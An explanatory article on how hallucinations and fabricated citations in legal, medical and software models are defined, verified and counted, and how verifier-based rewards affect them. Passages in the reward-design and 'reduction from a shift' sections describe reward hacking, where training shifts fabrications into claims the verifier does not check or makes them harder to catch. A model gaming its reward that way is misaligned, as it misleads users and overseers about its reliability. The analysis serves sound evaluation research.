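# Measuring hallucination in domain-specific language models, and how reward design affects it

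## Hallucinations, verifiers and rewards

A language model generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Researchers call its output a hallucination when it reads as a statement of fact but is false, or has no support in the world or in the documents the user supplied. In law, medicine, software and science, a hallucination often names something specific, such as a court decision, a journal article or a software package, and anyone with the right database can check whether it exists. Researchers can therefore count many of these hallucinations. Developers can also automate the check, use it to score a model's answers, and train the model towards answers that score well.

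A well-documented example comes from a federal lawsuit in New York, in which Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer asked ChatGPT to "provide case law in support" of the view that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. One of the cases it supplied was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). The citation has the correct form, with two parties, a volume and page of the Federal Reporter, an appeals court and a year. But the judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) records that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit confirmed that the decision was not authentic, and that no party named Varghese had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The docket number belonged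 to another case, and the page reference led to *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different appeals court. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, the response was that the case "does indeed exist".

Filings like this have since become common. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a public database of court decisions on AI-hallucinated material, had found 1,398 by early May 2026. The count had reached 2,184 by 12 October, according to the legal software firm Vaquill (2026).

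### Errors, hallucinations and fabrications

The court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the *Varghese* opinion, and they filed an excerpt that ChatGPT had generated. Many of its quotation marks are unpaired, and the text breaks off without a conclusion. These are ordinary errors because they assert nothing false. The excerpt also cites *In re Rimstat*, a real decision, with the correct name and page number, to support its argument about bankruptcy, but *Rimstat* is about sanctions for attorney misconduct. This citation is a hallucination because it presents a falsehood about the decision as fact. *Varghese* itself is a fabrication, meaning a hallucination that names something that does not exist. Fabrications are therefore a type of hallucination, and hallucinations are a type of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) likewise treats hallucinations as the special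 case of errors that are plausible falsehoods.

Whether a model's answer counts as false depends on what it is compared with. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, give the example of a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, they took place. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but contradicts the document. Output that contradicts the supplied source is usually called an intrinsic hallucination. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Such material is often true, according to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025).

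Bang and colleagues instead judge extrinsic hallucinations against the model's training data. If that data ends in September 2023 and the model gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, they would call the answer outdated but not hallucinated. This is reasonable, since a model cannot report what happened after its data ends. But outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, and a lawyer who relies on a superseded rule is still wrong about the current law. Here, the outdated answer counts as a hallucination because it is false about the world.

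Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to settle such disputes by proposing that anyone who calls a claim hallucinated should specify the reference (a document, a database, a program), how much of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. A claim that is false according to that reference is a hallucination. They mark a claim "unknown" if the reference cannot settle it, and do not automatically count it as a hallucination. Other researchers do count unsupported claims, as does the definition used here, so the two approaches can give different counts for the same answers.

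### How training makes a model, and a domain-specific one

Developers first pre-train a model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue text plausibly. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages and e-books. The layout of a legal citation recurs constantly in such text, while the page number of a particular case may hardly appear, so a model could learn the layout far better than the page number.

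Post-training then shapes how the model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In training on human preferences, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that its answers earn a higher predicted score, called the reward. This method is vulnerable to hallucinations because a person comparing two answers may well prefer the one with an impressive citation without looking the citation up.

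In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) added a final training stage they called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier replaces the model of human preference, and an answer earns a reward only if the verifier accepts it. They applied RLVR to Meta's Llama 3.1 models after supervised and preference training, for skills such as mathematics and following precise instructions.

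A model becomes domain-specific when developers train it further on one field or give it that field's documents and tools. In one experiment in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), training a small general model on another 150 billion tokens of mathematics raised its score on a set of school maths problems from 2.9% to 20.5%. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents and gives the model what it finds. Without retrieval, the model answers closed-book, from memory. Tools let the model run a calculation or query a database. Models adapted in these ways can still hallucinate. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites hallucination rates of 17% to 33% for legal research systems that use retrieval, and some court decisions in Charlotin's database list specialist legal products, including CoCounsel and a LexisNexis assistant, as the tools used for the filings.

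### What a verifier can confirm

The simplest verifier compares the model's final answer with a known one. DeepSeek-AI trained its R1 model on 26,000 maths questions this way, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise the same expression written in two forms, as one such verifier. The reasoning may be wrong even when the final answer matches. On the multiple-choice science questions in the same training set, which have four to eight options each, a blind guess will sometimes match.

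For software, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Passing shows that the code behaves correctly on those inputs, and how much more it shows depends on the tests. DeepSeek-AI had to build its own tests for several thousand competition problems because the originals were not public. It had a model write candidate tests, discarded those that known correct solutions failed, and kept those that exposed known bad solutions. The resulting tests could still miss a fault that none of the bad solutions contained.

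DeepSeek-AI left mathematical proofs out of R1's training questions because their correctness is hard to determine. This is true of proofs in ordinary prose, but if the model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, a proof checker can verify that every inference follows from the rules. That is about as strong as verification gets, though it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. If the translation into Lean is wrong, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

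Looking a name up in a register of cases, papers or packages is the most direct test for fabrication, but the *Varghese* excerpt shows that the result depends on which details are checked. A program that checked only whether 925 F.3d 1339 leads to a real case would have accepted the citation, since it leads to *J.D. v. Azar*. A program that checked only the name would have accepted *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, which the excerpt cites as a 2008 appeals court decision, although the Supreme Court decided the real *Zicherman* in 1996. A lookup that matches name, volume, page and court together would catch both errors. It would still accept *Rimstat*, because the register can confirm that a case exists but not that it supports the argument. Charlotin's database has separate categories for fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented cases, and a plain lookup can find only fabricated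 ones.

A failed lookup can mean that the source doesn't exist or that the register is incomplete. Mata's lawyer searched for *Varghese* and found nothing, but his firm's research service had limited access to federal cases. He told the court he had thought, "Maybe it's unpublished."

Many claims can't be looked up in a register, so developers use a second language model to judge them. The judge typically splits an answer into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, then searches for evidence on each one and decides whether the evidence supports it. It can therefore assess whether *Rimstat* bears on bankruptcy, which a lookup cannot. But its verdict is also the output of a language model, and is no better than the evidence the search found. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, warn that changes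 as small as reordering the options can shift judges' scores by as much as the improvements that papers report. They recommend using a programmatic verifier wherever one exists.

### From a verdict to a change in the model

Training needs a method for turning a verdict of 1 or 0 into a change to the model. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Answers above the average become more likely, and answers below it less likely. An older method, PPO, uses an additional model to estimate the baseline for comparison. That model is often about as large as the one being trained, and GRPO avoids the extra computation by using the group's average instead.

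Suppose the question is "What year did the Supreme Court decide *Zicherman*?", the verifier accepts only "1996", and the procedure samples four answers. (*DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.) If one answer is correct, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43, to get the advantage.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
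|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1995 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2008 | 0 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.58 |

Training now makes "1996" more likely and the other three less likely, but limits the size of each update. A penalty also keeps the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

In the last row, the model abstains, or declines to answer, and this reward scores that the same as a wrong year. The advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model then learns nothing from the question apart from the effect of that penalty. The reward therefore doesn't discourage invention on questions where the model invents an answer every time.

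In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage. If the first answer had read "1996, as the court later confirmed in *Varghese*", and the verifier had extracted only the year, training would have reinforced the fabricated case along with the correct date.

### Fewer fabrications, or fabrications elsewhere

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while doing worse at what the reward was meant to represent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents RLVR as largely a cure, because a deterministic verifier leaves no flawed reward model to exploit. The only failure it acknowledges is an answer that passes verification without being correct. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025), however, describes hand-designed rewards as vulnerable to hacking too. The disagreement is partly about terminology, since an incorrect answer that passes verification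 is reward hacking by the definition above. This failure matters most for hallucination, and the *Guide* understates it, because an answer in law or medicine contains many claims and a verifier may check only one of them.

Changes in abstention can hide a similar problem. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions and found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unattempted, while DeepSeek-R1, which had much more reinforcement learning, left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Its accuracy was modest on the questions that only it attempted. The ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 32 billion parameters left 2,492 questions unattempted, while the version trained with reinforcement learning left 63. Both were about 17% accurate on the questions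 they both attempted. Rewards cannot fully explain the drop in abstention, because a version trained only to imitate worked reasoning left just 76 questions unattempted.

A drop in invented cases after training can therefore have more than one explanation. The model may have learned to cite real cases that support its point, or to abstain when it has none. It may also have learned to cite real cases that do not support the point, as the *Varghese* excerpt did with *Rimstat*, or to invent quotations or supporting details that the verifier doesn't check. The only way to tell whether training against a verifier reduces fabrication or shifts it is to count hallucinations in both the checked and unchecked parts of the answer, before and after training.

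## How a fabrication is defined and counted

A hallucination rate depends on four choices: what to count as an item, which items are hallucinated, what total to divide by, and who or what does the judging. Evaluators who choose differently can rank two models in opposite orders based on the same answers. Comparing one model before and after training therefore means little unless all four choices stay fixed.

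### What the count is divided by

Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 30. Model B gets 70 right and 25 wrong, and abstains on 5.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 30% (30 of 100) | 25% (25 of 100) |
| attempted questions | 43% (30 of 70) | 26% (25 of 95) |
| questions not answered correctly | 50% (30 of 60) | 83% (25 of 30) |

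B gives more right answers than A and fewer wrong ones, yet it looks far worse on the bottom row. A user who wants to know how many wrong answers to expect from 100 questions needs the share of all questions, while a user deciding whether to trust a given answer needs the share of attempts. The share of questions not answered correctly measures only how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one.

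Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, uses this narrower ratio. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its benchmark of 6,000 closed-book questions in fields that include law, health and software engineering. They tell each model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). "Partially correct" covers answers at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. Their formula is:

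hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Correct answers appear nowhere in it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the benchmark, keeps the same definition.

This hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI article, instead describes it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". The article gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

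The narrower ratio has the advantage that easy questions don't dilute it. If the testers dropped 20 questions that both A and B had answered correctly, wrong answers would rise from 30% to 37.5% of all questions for A, and from 25% to 31% for B, although neither model had changed. Their rates under the Artificial Analysis formula would stay at 50% and 83%. Testers do drop easy questions in practice. Version 1.1 removed those that most models could already answer, and most models' overall scores fell as a result.

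But the formula can also penalise improvement. If B correctly answered the five questions on which it had abstained, its rate would rise from 83% to 100%, even though it would still have the same 25 wrong answers. A model can also achieve a low rate with few correct answers. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current leaderboard, and a model that abstained on everything would score a perfect 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes an index, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), which gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 45. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the index has a similar weakness, since a model that always abstained would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested.

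The choice of ratio can decide whether a training method appears to work. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026) announces a small model that the company trained, in a dedicated reinforcement learning stage, to abstain on questions beyond its reliable knowledge. On the Artificial Analysis formula, its hallucination rate is 36.5%, against 86.1% for Alibaba's larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Combined with the published accuracies (8.7% and 18.8%), these rates imply that the Liquid model answered about 33% of all questions wrongly and the Qwen model about 70%. But leaving partial answers aside, about 79% of each model's attempted answers were wrong. The Liquid model gives far fewer answers, but a user has no more reason to believe the ones it gives.

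The new model compares more favorably with its own predecessor. Wrong answers fell from 92% of attempts to 79%, so the new model is somewhat more reliable when it does answer, although it also had about three times as much pre-training. On the Artificial Analysis formula, the rate fell from 92.5% to 36.5%.

### References and whole answers

Changing the item counted can change a rate as much as changing the divisor. Suppose ten answers contain eight references each, and eight of the 80 references are invented. The rate per reference is 10%. The rate per answer, meaning the share of answers with at least one invented reference, is 10% if all eight are in one answer and 80% if they are in eight different answers. If each reference independently had a 10% chance of being invented, about 57% of answers would contain at least one.

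For a lawyer, the rate per answer is often more relevant, because a court may impose sanctions over a single invented case. Artificial Analysis counts per answer in its version of a benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company. A piece of legal work that meets every grading criterion still gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. The rate per reference is better for comparing how prone two models are to inventing references, since it doesn't penalise a model for citing more.

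A per-citation rate can hide a growing problem because it doesn't reflect how many citations each document contains. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting prompts and found that newer models cite more cases per document. If each citation has a 5% chance of being hallucinated and errors are independent, a document with four citations has a 19% chance of containing at least one hallucinated citation, and a document with twelve has a 46% chance. The model is no more likely to invent any given citation, but opposing counsel and the judge have more citations to check and find something wrong more often.

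### Scoring an answer claim by claim

References are easy to count because they come as separate items, but much of an answer in medicine or law is prose, and one sentence can be partly true. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information. Marking each sentence right or wrong would have hidden this mix, so the paper scored atomic claims instead. Later claim-by-claim methods build on this approach.

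The sentence "In *Varghese*, a 2019 decision, the Eleventh Circuit held that bankruptcy pauses the time limit" contains separate claims about the court, the year and the holding. A program searches a chosen source for passages relevant to each claim. A judge then labels the claim as supported, refuted or uncertain, where "uncertain" means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes it. The fabrication rate is the share of claims with a bad label.

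Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the source and asked for biographies of 183 people. Paid annotators corrected a machine-made list of claims, and others labelled each claim, at a cost of about $4 per biography. To cut the cost, the researchers then had a language model label each claim by giving it the retrieved passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". The best automated versions came within two percentage points of the human score.

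Part of that accuracy came from mistakes cancelling out. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller model combined with a second method, but it mostly erred by accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support, so it overstated the overall score. The combination wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims at about the same rate, and its total often came closer to the human one. This cancelling is harmless in a measurement, but errors do not cancel in the same way in training, because each verdict rewards or penalises a particular answer.

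FActScore calculates the share of supported claims in each answer and then averages across answers, leaving out abstentions. Suppose one answer has 10 claims, 5 of them unsupported, and another has 60 claims, 6 of them unsupported. Averaging the two answers gives an unsupported rate of 30%, while pooling all 70 claims gives 16%. Both figures are correct, but a model that learns to write longer answers can change one without much affecting the other.

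*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, restates the method's assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim matters equally, and the source does not contradict itself. These assumptions are reasonable for biographies, which is partly why Min and colleagues chose biographies. They are much less reasonable in medicine, where a wrong dose would count the same as a wrong hospital name, or in law, where two appeals courts may disagree.

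### What to do with uncertain claims

Suppose a judge labels 100 claims and finds 70 supported, 10 refuted and 20 uncertain. Counting only refuted claims as hallucinations gives a rate of 10%. Dropping the uncertain claims gives 12.5%, or 10 out of 80. Counting them as hallucinations as well gives 30%.

FActScore counts as an error any relevant claim that Wikipedia does not support, even though the claim may be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI, a system that searches the web before answering. Only 13 contradicted an individual sentence in Wikipedia. Another seven would probably have appeared on the relevant page if true, such as a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. In three cases the annotators were wrong, typically because the information was missing from the person's own page. One of these concerned Zamfir Arbore's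 work for a newspaper, which Wikipedia mentions on the newspaper's page.

The treatment of irrelevant claims can also change the measured rate of unsupported claims. Annotators labeled a claim irrelevant if it did not answer the prompt or if it depended on an earlier unsupported claim. The published scores keep these claims in the denominator, so Perplexity scores 71.5% and the other 28.5% of its claims count as unsupported. Without the irrelevant claims, the unsupported share would be about 15%. The change for ChatGPT is smaller, from 42% to 35%, because Perplexity more often copied search results that had little to do with the person in the prompt.

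The definition used here counts unsupported output as hallucination, so the rate in the example of 100 claims would be 30%. But a claim may be labelled uncertain because the search was poor, so the safest practice is to publish both figures, with 10% as the share that the evidence contradicts and 30% as the upper limit. This is especially important after training, because if a reward penalises only refuted claims, a model could raise its score by making claims too obscure or vague for any search to settle. That would lower the 10% figure without changing the 30% figure.

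### Hard cases

The definitions also need to cover references that are partly right. Citing a real paper with the wrong year is a hallucination but not a fabrication, since a reader can still find the paper. A strict match on title, author and year would count the paper as missing. Strict matching can even reject a correct citation, since a paper may have two legitimate years. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), for example, first appeared online in 2025 but is in conference proceedings dated 2026. A sensible rule is to count an error as a wrong detail if the details together still identify one existing work, and to count the reference as a fabrication if its title, authors and journal fit no single work, even if each of them is real.

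Many published hallucination rates exclude citations to real cases, such as *Rimstat*, that do not support the point they are cited for. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson count a citation as hallucinated only if the case does not exist or its name does not match the volume and page. They describe the result as a lower bound.

The test set in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such an omission can matter. Built to test judging models, it contains 624 claims with citations to web pages, many of which the researchers deliberately altered. In one, the claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum cites a calculus textbook. The page opens and covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums. Across the set, 2% of citations fail if the link only has to open, 21% fail if the page must be relevant, and 82% fail if it must support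 the claim. Natural errors would be much rarer than these planted ones, but a verifier that only opens links would miss nearly all errors of either kind.

A reference may include a valid DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to a paper, that belongs to a different paper from the one named. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson counted a similar legal citation, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", as hallucinated because that volume and page lead to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The evaluator should look up the title as well as the DOI. If a real paper has that title, the model has attached the wrong identifier to it. If no such paper exists, the reference is fabricated even though its link works, like *Varghese*, an invented case whose volume and page led to a real one.

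If a model recommends a software package that does not exist, the recommendation is a fabrication even if someone later registers the name. That person may be an attacker hoping that programmers will install the package. An evaluator who checks old answers against the current register will find the package and record a lower fabrication rate for the same answers. The evaluator should therefore use a copy of the register from the date of the answer, or at least compare the package's registration date with it. Querying the live register during training is worse, because the training process would start to reward the invented name as soon as an attacker registered it.

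### Correcting for the verifier's mistakes

The counts so far assume that the verifier is always right. Suppose that 5% of a model's references are fabrications, and that the verifier catches 90% of fabrications but also flags 5% of sound references, perhaps because its register is incomplete. Out of 2,000 references, 100 are fabrications, and the verifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 95 of the 1,900 sound references. In total it flags 185 references, or 9.25%, almost double the true fabrication rate. More than half of the flagged references are sound.

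If the two error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let m be the measured rate, s the share of fabrications that the verifier catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Then:

true rate = (m − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (9.25% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 5%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that judge other models' answers, where researchers usually report the judge's raw score.

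They also show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the figures above, the verifier would overstate any fabrication rate below 33%. It would also understate improvements. If training halved the true rate from 5% to 2.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 9.25% to 7.1%. Even a model that never fabricated anything would have a measured rate of 5%.

A single figure for the verifier's accuracy isn't enough to make the correction. Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, built a rule-based checker that compares summaries of hospital stays with patient records. On 3,786 claims from 104 summaries, it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.82. Precision is the share of the items a checker picks out that are correct picks, and it depends on how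 common such items are. With the same error rates, the verifier in the example would have a precision of 95% if half of the references were fabrications, but only 49% at the true rate of 5%. Leung and colleagues found that, among eight judging models, those with similar scores on F1, a single score that combines precision and recall, differed substantially in how often they accepted bad citations and rejected good ones.

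Evaluators therefore have to estimate s and f by having people label a sample of items that the verifier has also judged. The sample needs to be surprisingly large. Suppose people label 200 fabrications and 200 sound references, and the verifier's error rates come out exactly as above. Even with an unlimited number of references to measure, the variance formula in Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6% to 8.4% around the corrected rate of 5%. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating the verifier's error rate on sound references, because they far outnumber fabrications in the model's output. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then concentrating on whichever group contributes more uncertainty. They treat the human labels as the truth, which is an approximation, since pairs of annotators in the FActScore study agreed on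 between 88% and 96% of labels, depending on the model.

### When the same correction misleads

Estimating the verifier's error rates once and reusing them for every model would save a lot of labelling. Lee and colleagues show that this works if the verifier's errors depend only on whether an item is right or wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the item. The correction divides by s − f, usually called Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flags right and wrong items equally often. A small J therefore magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates.

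Fiedler had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09, barely better than chance, on those from Gemma 3 12B. Applying the same correction to both models could reverse their ranking, with a confidence interval that excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, the judge behaved more consistently and the estimates were much better. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting a comparison.

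An alternative method, PPI++, was more stable in his simulations. It starts with an estimate from human labels on a small sample of a model's own answers, then adjusts that estimate according to how the verifier's verdicts on the full set differ from those on the sample. This requires new human labels for every model, which a shared correction would avoid.

A model should be treated as two different models before and after training for this purpose. Suppose 10% of a model's references are fabrications, and the verifier has the same error rates as before. The measured rate is then 13.5%. Training against this verifier leaves the true rate at 10% but makes the fabrications more convincing, so the verifier catches only half of them. The measured rate falls to 9.5%, and correcting it with the old error rates gives 5.3%. The fabrication rate appears to have almost halved, although it has not changed.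 Only fresh human labels on the trained model's output would reveal the mistake.

### Telling a reduction from a shift

A fair comparison also has to account for how much the model outputs. For example, evaluators might compare a legal model's answers to the same prompts before and after a developer trains it against a verifier that checks whether each cited case exists.

| | Before training | After training |
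|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 500 | 250 |
| Fabricated cases (checked by the verifier) | 50 | 5 |
| False quotations and misdescribed holdings (not checked) | 40 | 45 |
| All hallucinations per 100 correct claims | 18 | 20 |

Fabricated cases have fallen by 90%, and hallucinations of all kinds have fallen from 90 to 50. Either figure alone suggests an improvement, but the model now makes half as many correct claims, and its hallucinations per 100 correct claims have risen from 18 to 20. The rate for hallucinations that the verifier checks has fallen from 10 to 2, while the rate for those it does not check has risen from 8 to 18. The training has shifted hallucinations from the kinds the verifier checks to the kinds it does not. If the unchecked rate had stayed at 8, the total would have fallen to 10, and the developer could fairly have called it a reduction.

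Dividing by the number of correct claims is only a rough way to compare the two versions, because it assumes that hallucinations grow in proportion to length. Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning, so longer answers tend to have higher hallucination rates. It is better to have both versions produce the same number of correct claims, for example by adjusting the length requested in the prompt. With short questions, evaluators can rank a model's answers by its stated confidence and discard the least confident until both versions have the same number of correct answers.

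To compare models A and B this way, evaluators would discard some of B's answers until 40 of its 70 right answers remained, to match A. Even if B's confidence were useless, so that this amounted to discarding answers at random, B would be left with about 14 wrong answers, against A's 30. B is clearly the better model, despite its rate of 83% on the Artificial Analysis formula. By the same method, there is almost no difference between Liquid AI's model and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Discarding the Qwen model's answers at random until it matched the Liquid model's 8.7 right answers per 100 questions would leave it with about 32 wrong ones, against the Liquid model's 33. If the Qwen model's confidence were at all informative, it would come out ahead.

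A hallucination should count as checked only if the verifier actually tests for it. If the verifier tests only whether a DOI resolves, an invented title with a working DOI is unchecked, even though the developer may think of the verifier as a check on references. The verifier that supplied the reward can't count unchecked hallucinations, so people, or a different verifier with its own measured error rates, have to examine a random sample of the unchecked claims from each version. A different verifier is also useful for counting checked hallucinations. Leung and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a weak judge raised that judge's scores without the same gains in scores from a panel of stronger judges.

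## Rates measured in law, medicine, software and science

Published hallucination rates for legal work range from about 1% to 88%. Newer models hallucinate less than the earliest ones, but much of the spread comes from differences in what evaluators ask and what they count as a hallucination.

### Legal questions answered from memory

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models closed-book questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as who wrote the opinion and what the court decided. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 88%. Most federal cases are obscure, and the rates would probably have been lower for well-known ones.

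Some of these questions have no simple recorded answer. For those, the researchers asked the same question twice and counted a hallucination if the two answers contradicted each other. This misses any error that the model repeats. Liu and colleagues later took 300 of the answers about what a case had decided and checked them in Westlaw, a subscription legal database. The consistency test had passed 115 of them, but only 42 of the 300 were free of hallucination, which raises the rate in this sample from 62% to 86%. Neither figure is a fair estimate for any one model, because the sample mixes several models and over-represents answers that had passed. But at least 73 of the 115 passes were wrong, and a developer who rewarded agreement between answers would reinforce such errors.

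Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) set a harder closed-book task in *LegalCiteBench*. They turned each of 1,000 recent US court opinions into questions a lawyer might ask, and had 21 models name the cases the court had cited. One question concerns a passenger in New Jersey whose car the police searched without a warrant, and the reference answer lists more than a dozen volume and page numbers. Answers are scored by F1 against such lists. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.80 out of 100, and 6.35 on a version that supplies some of the citations and asks for the rest.

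These scores don't mean the models invented over 90% of their citations. A court cites only some of the cases that would support its reasoning, so a model that names other suitable cases gets no credit for them. The researchers also limited most answers to 400 tokens, too few for a long list. Reviewers sorted a sample of the unmatched citations into four groups: nonexistent cases, garbled references to real cases, real cases that did not answer the question, and real cases that might have answered it. The researchers used this audit only to interpret the scores, so the benchmark gives no fabrication rate.

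Chen and colleagues measured how rarely models abstain by taking the answers that scored 40 or less and calculating the share that named a specific case instead of admitting uncertainty. This "misleading answer rate" was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for the other, GPT-5-mini. The prompt contributed to these high rates by telling the models to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly.

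Chen and colleagues also conclude that models are better at checking citations than at producing them, because scores on the checking tasks were much higher. Their marking scheme weakens this conclusion. In the task of finding citation errors, a model gets two marks out of five for wrongly reporting an error in a correct passage, or for noticing a real error but failing to correct it. A model that reported an error every time and never corrected one would therefore score 40 out of 100, and 16 of the 21 models scored between 41 and 48.

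The task of identifying a case from an anonymous description has the same problem. Naming the wrong case earns two marks out of five, and 18 of the 21 models scored between 34 and 44. One of the other three, a DeepSeek model with only 1.5 billion parameters, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12 points. That result is hard to believe, and the judging model, GPT-4o-mini, may have graded the answers incorrectly.

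### Citations in drafted documents

Rates are much lower when the model chooses which cases to cite. Liu and colleagues based their 92 drafting prompts on real filings in which AI had invented citations. They tested eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They used Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, to check over 8,000 citations for invented cases and mismatched names.

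The rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The improvement up to GPT-4o is larger than these rates suggest, because GPT-4o made fewer mistakes while citing lesser-known cases, which should be harder to recall correctly. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, which typically had over 500 later citations, while the typical case cited by one GPT-4o version had 105.

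The later rise is harder to explain. The GPT-4o models cited the least-known cases, so obscurity does not explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. The difference is also unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). But the comparison covers only one company's free product, and the series ended a year ago. It shows that a new model does not always invent fewer cases than the last, but not that rates are now rising.

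### Errors that a count of invented cases leaves out

Liu and colleagues also sorted the citation errors they found in court filings into five types. They then planted errors of each type in excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed before 2022, and tested whether models with search tools could find the errors.

| Type of error | Example | Share that GPT-5 found |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | *Graham v. Nyquist* (1974), which matches no case | over 80% |
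| Name and number from different cases | *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.*, with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | over 80% |
| Wrong page | page 511 for a passage on page 514 | 52.8% |
| False quotation | words attributed to *Chambers v. NASCO* that the decision doesn't contain | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented case | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, cited for a point about defamation that it doesn't make | 83.2% |

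The 6.57% rate for GPT-5.1 covers only the first two rows. Nobody knows how often the same drafts quoted or described real cases wrongly.

The high detection rates in those two rows may not carry over to real filings. The researchers invented citations to series of law reports that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", and a model could spot some of these without looking anything up. *Varghese* was harder to spot because it used a real series, the Federal Reporter.

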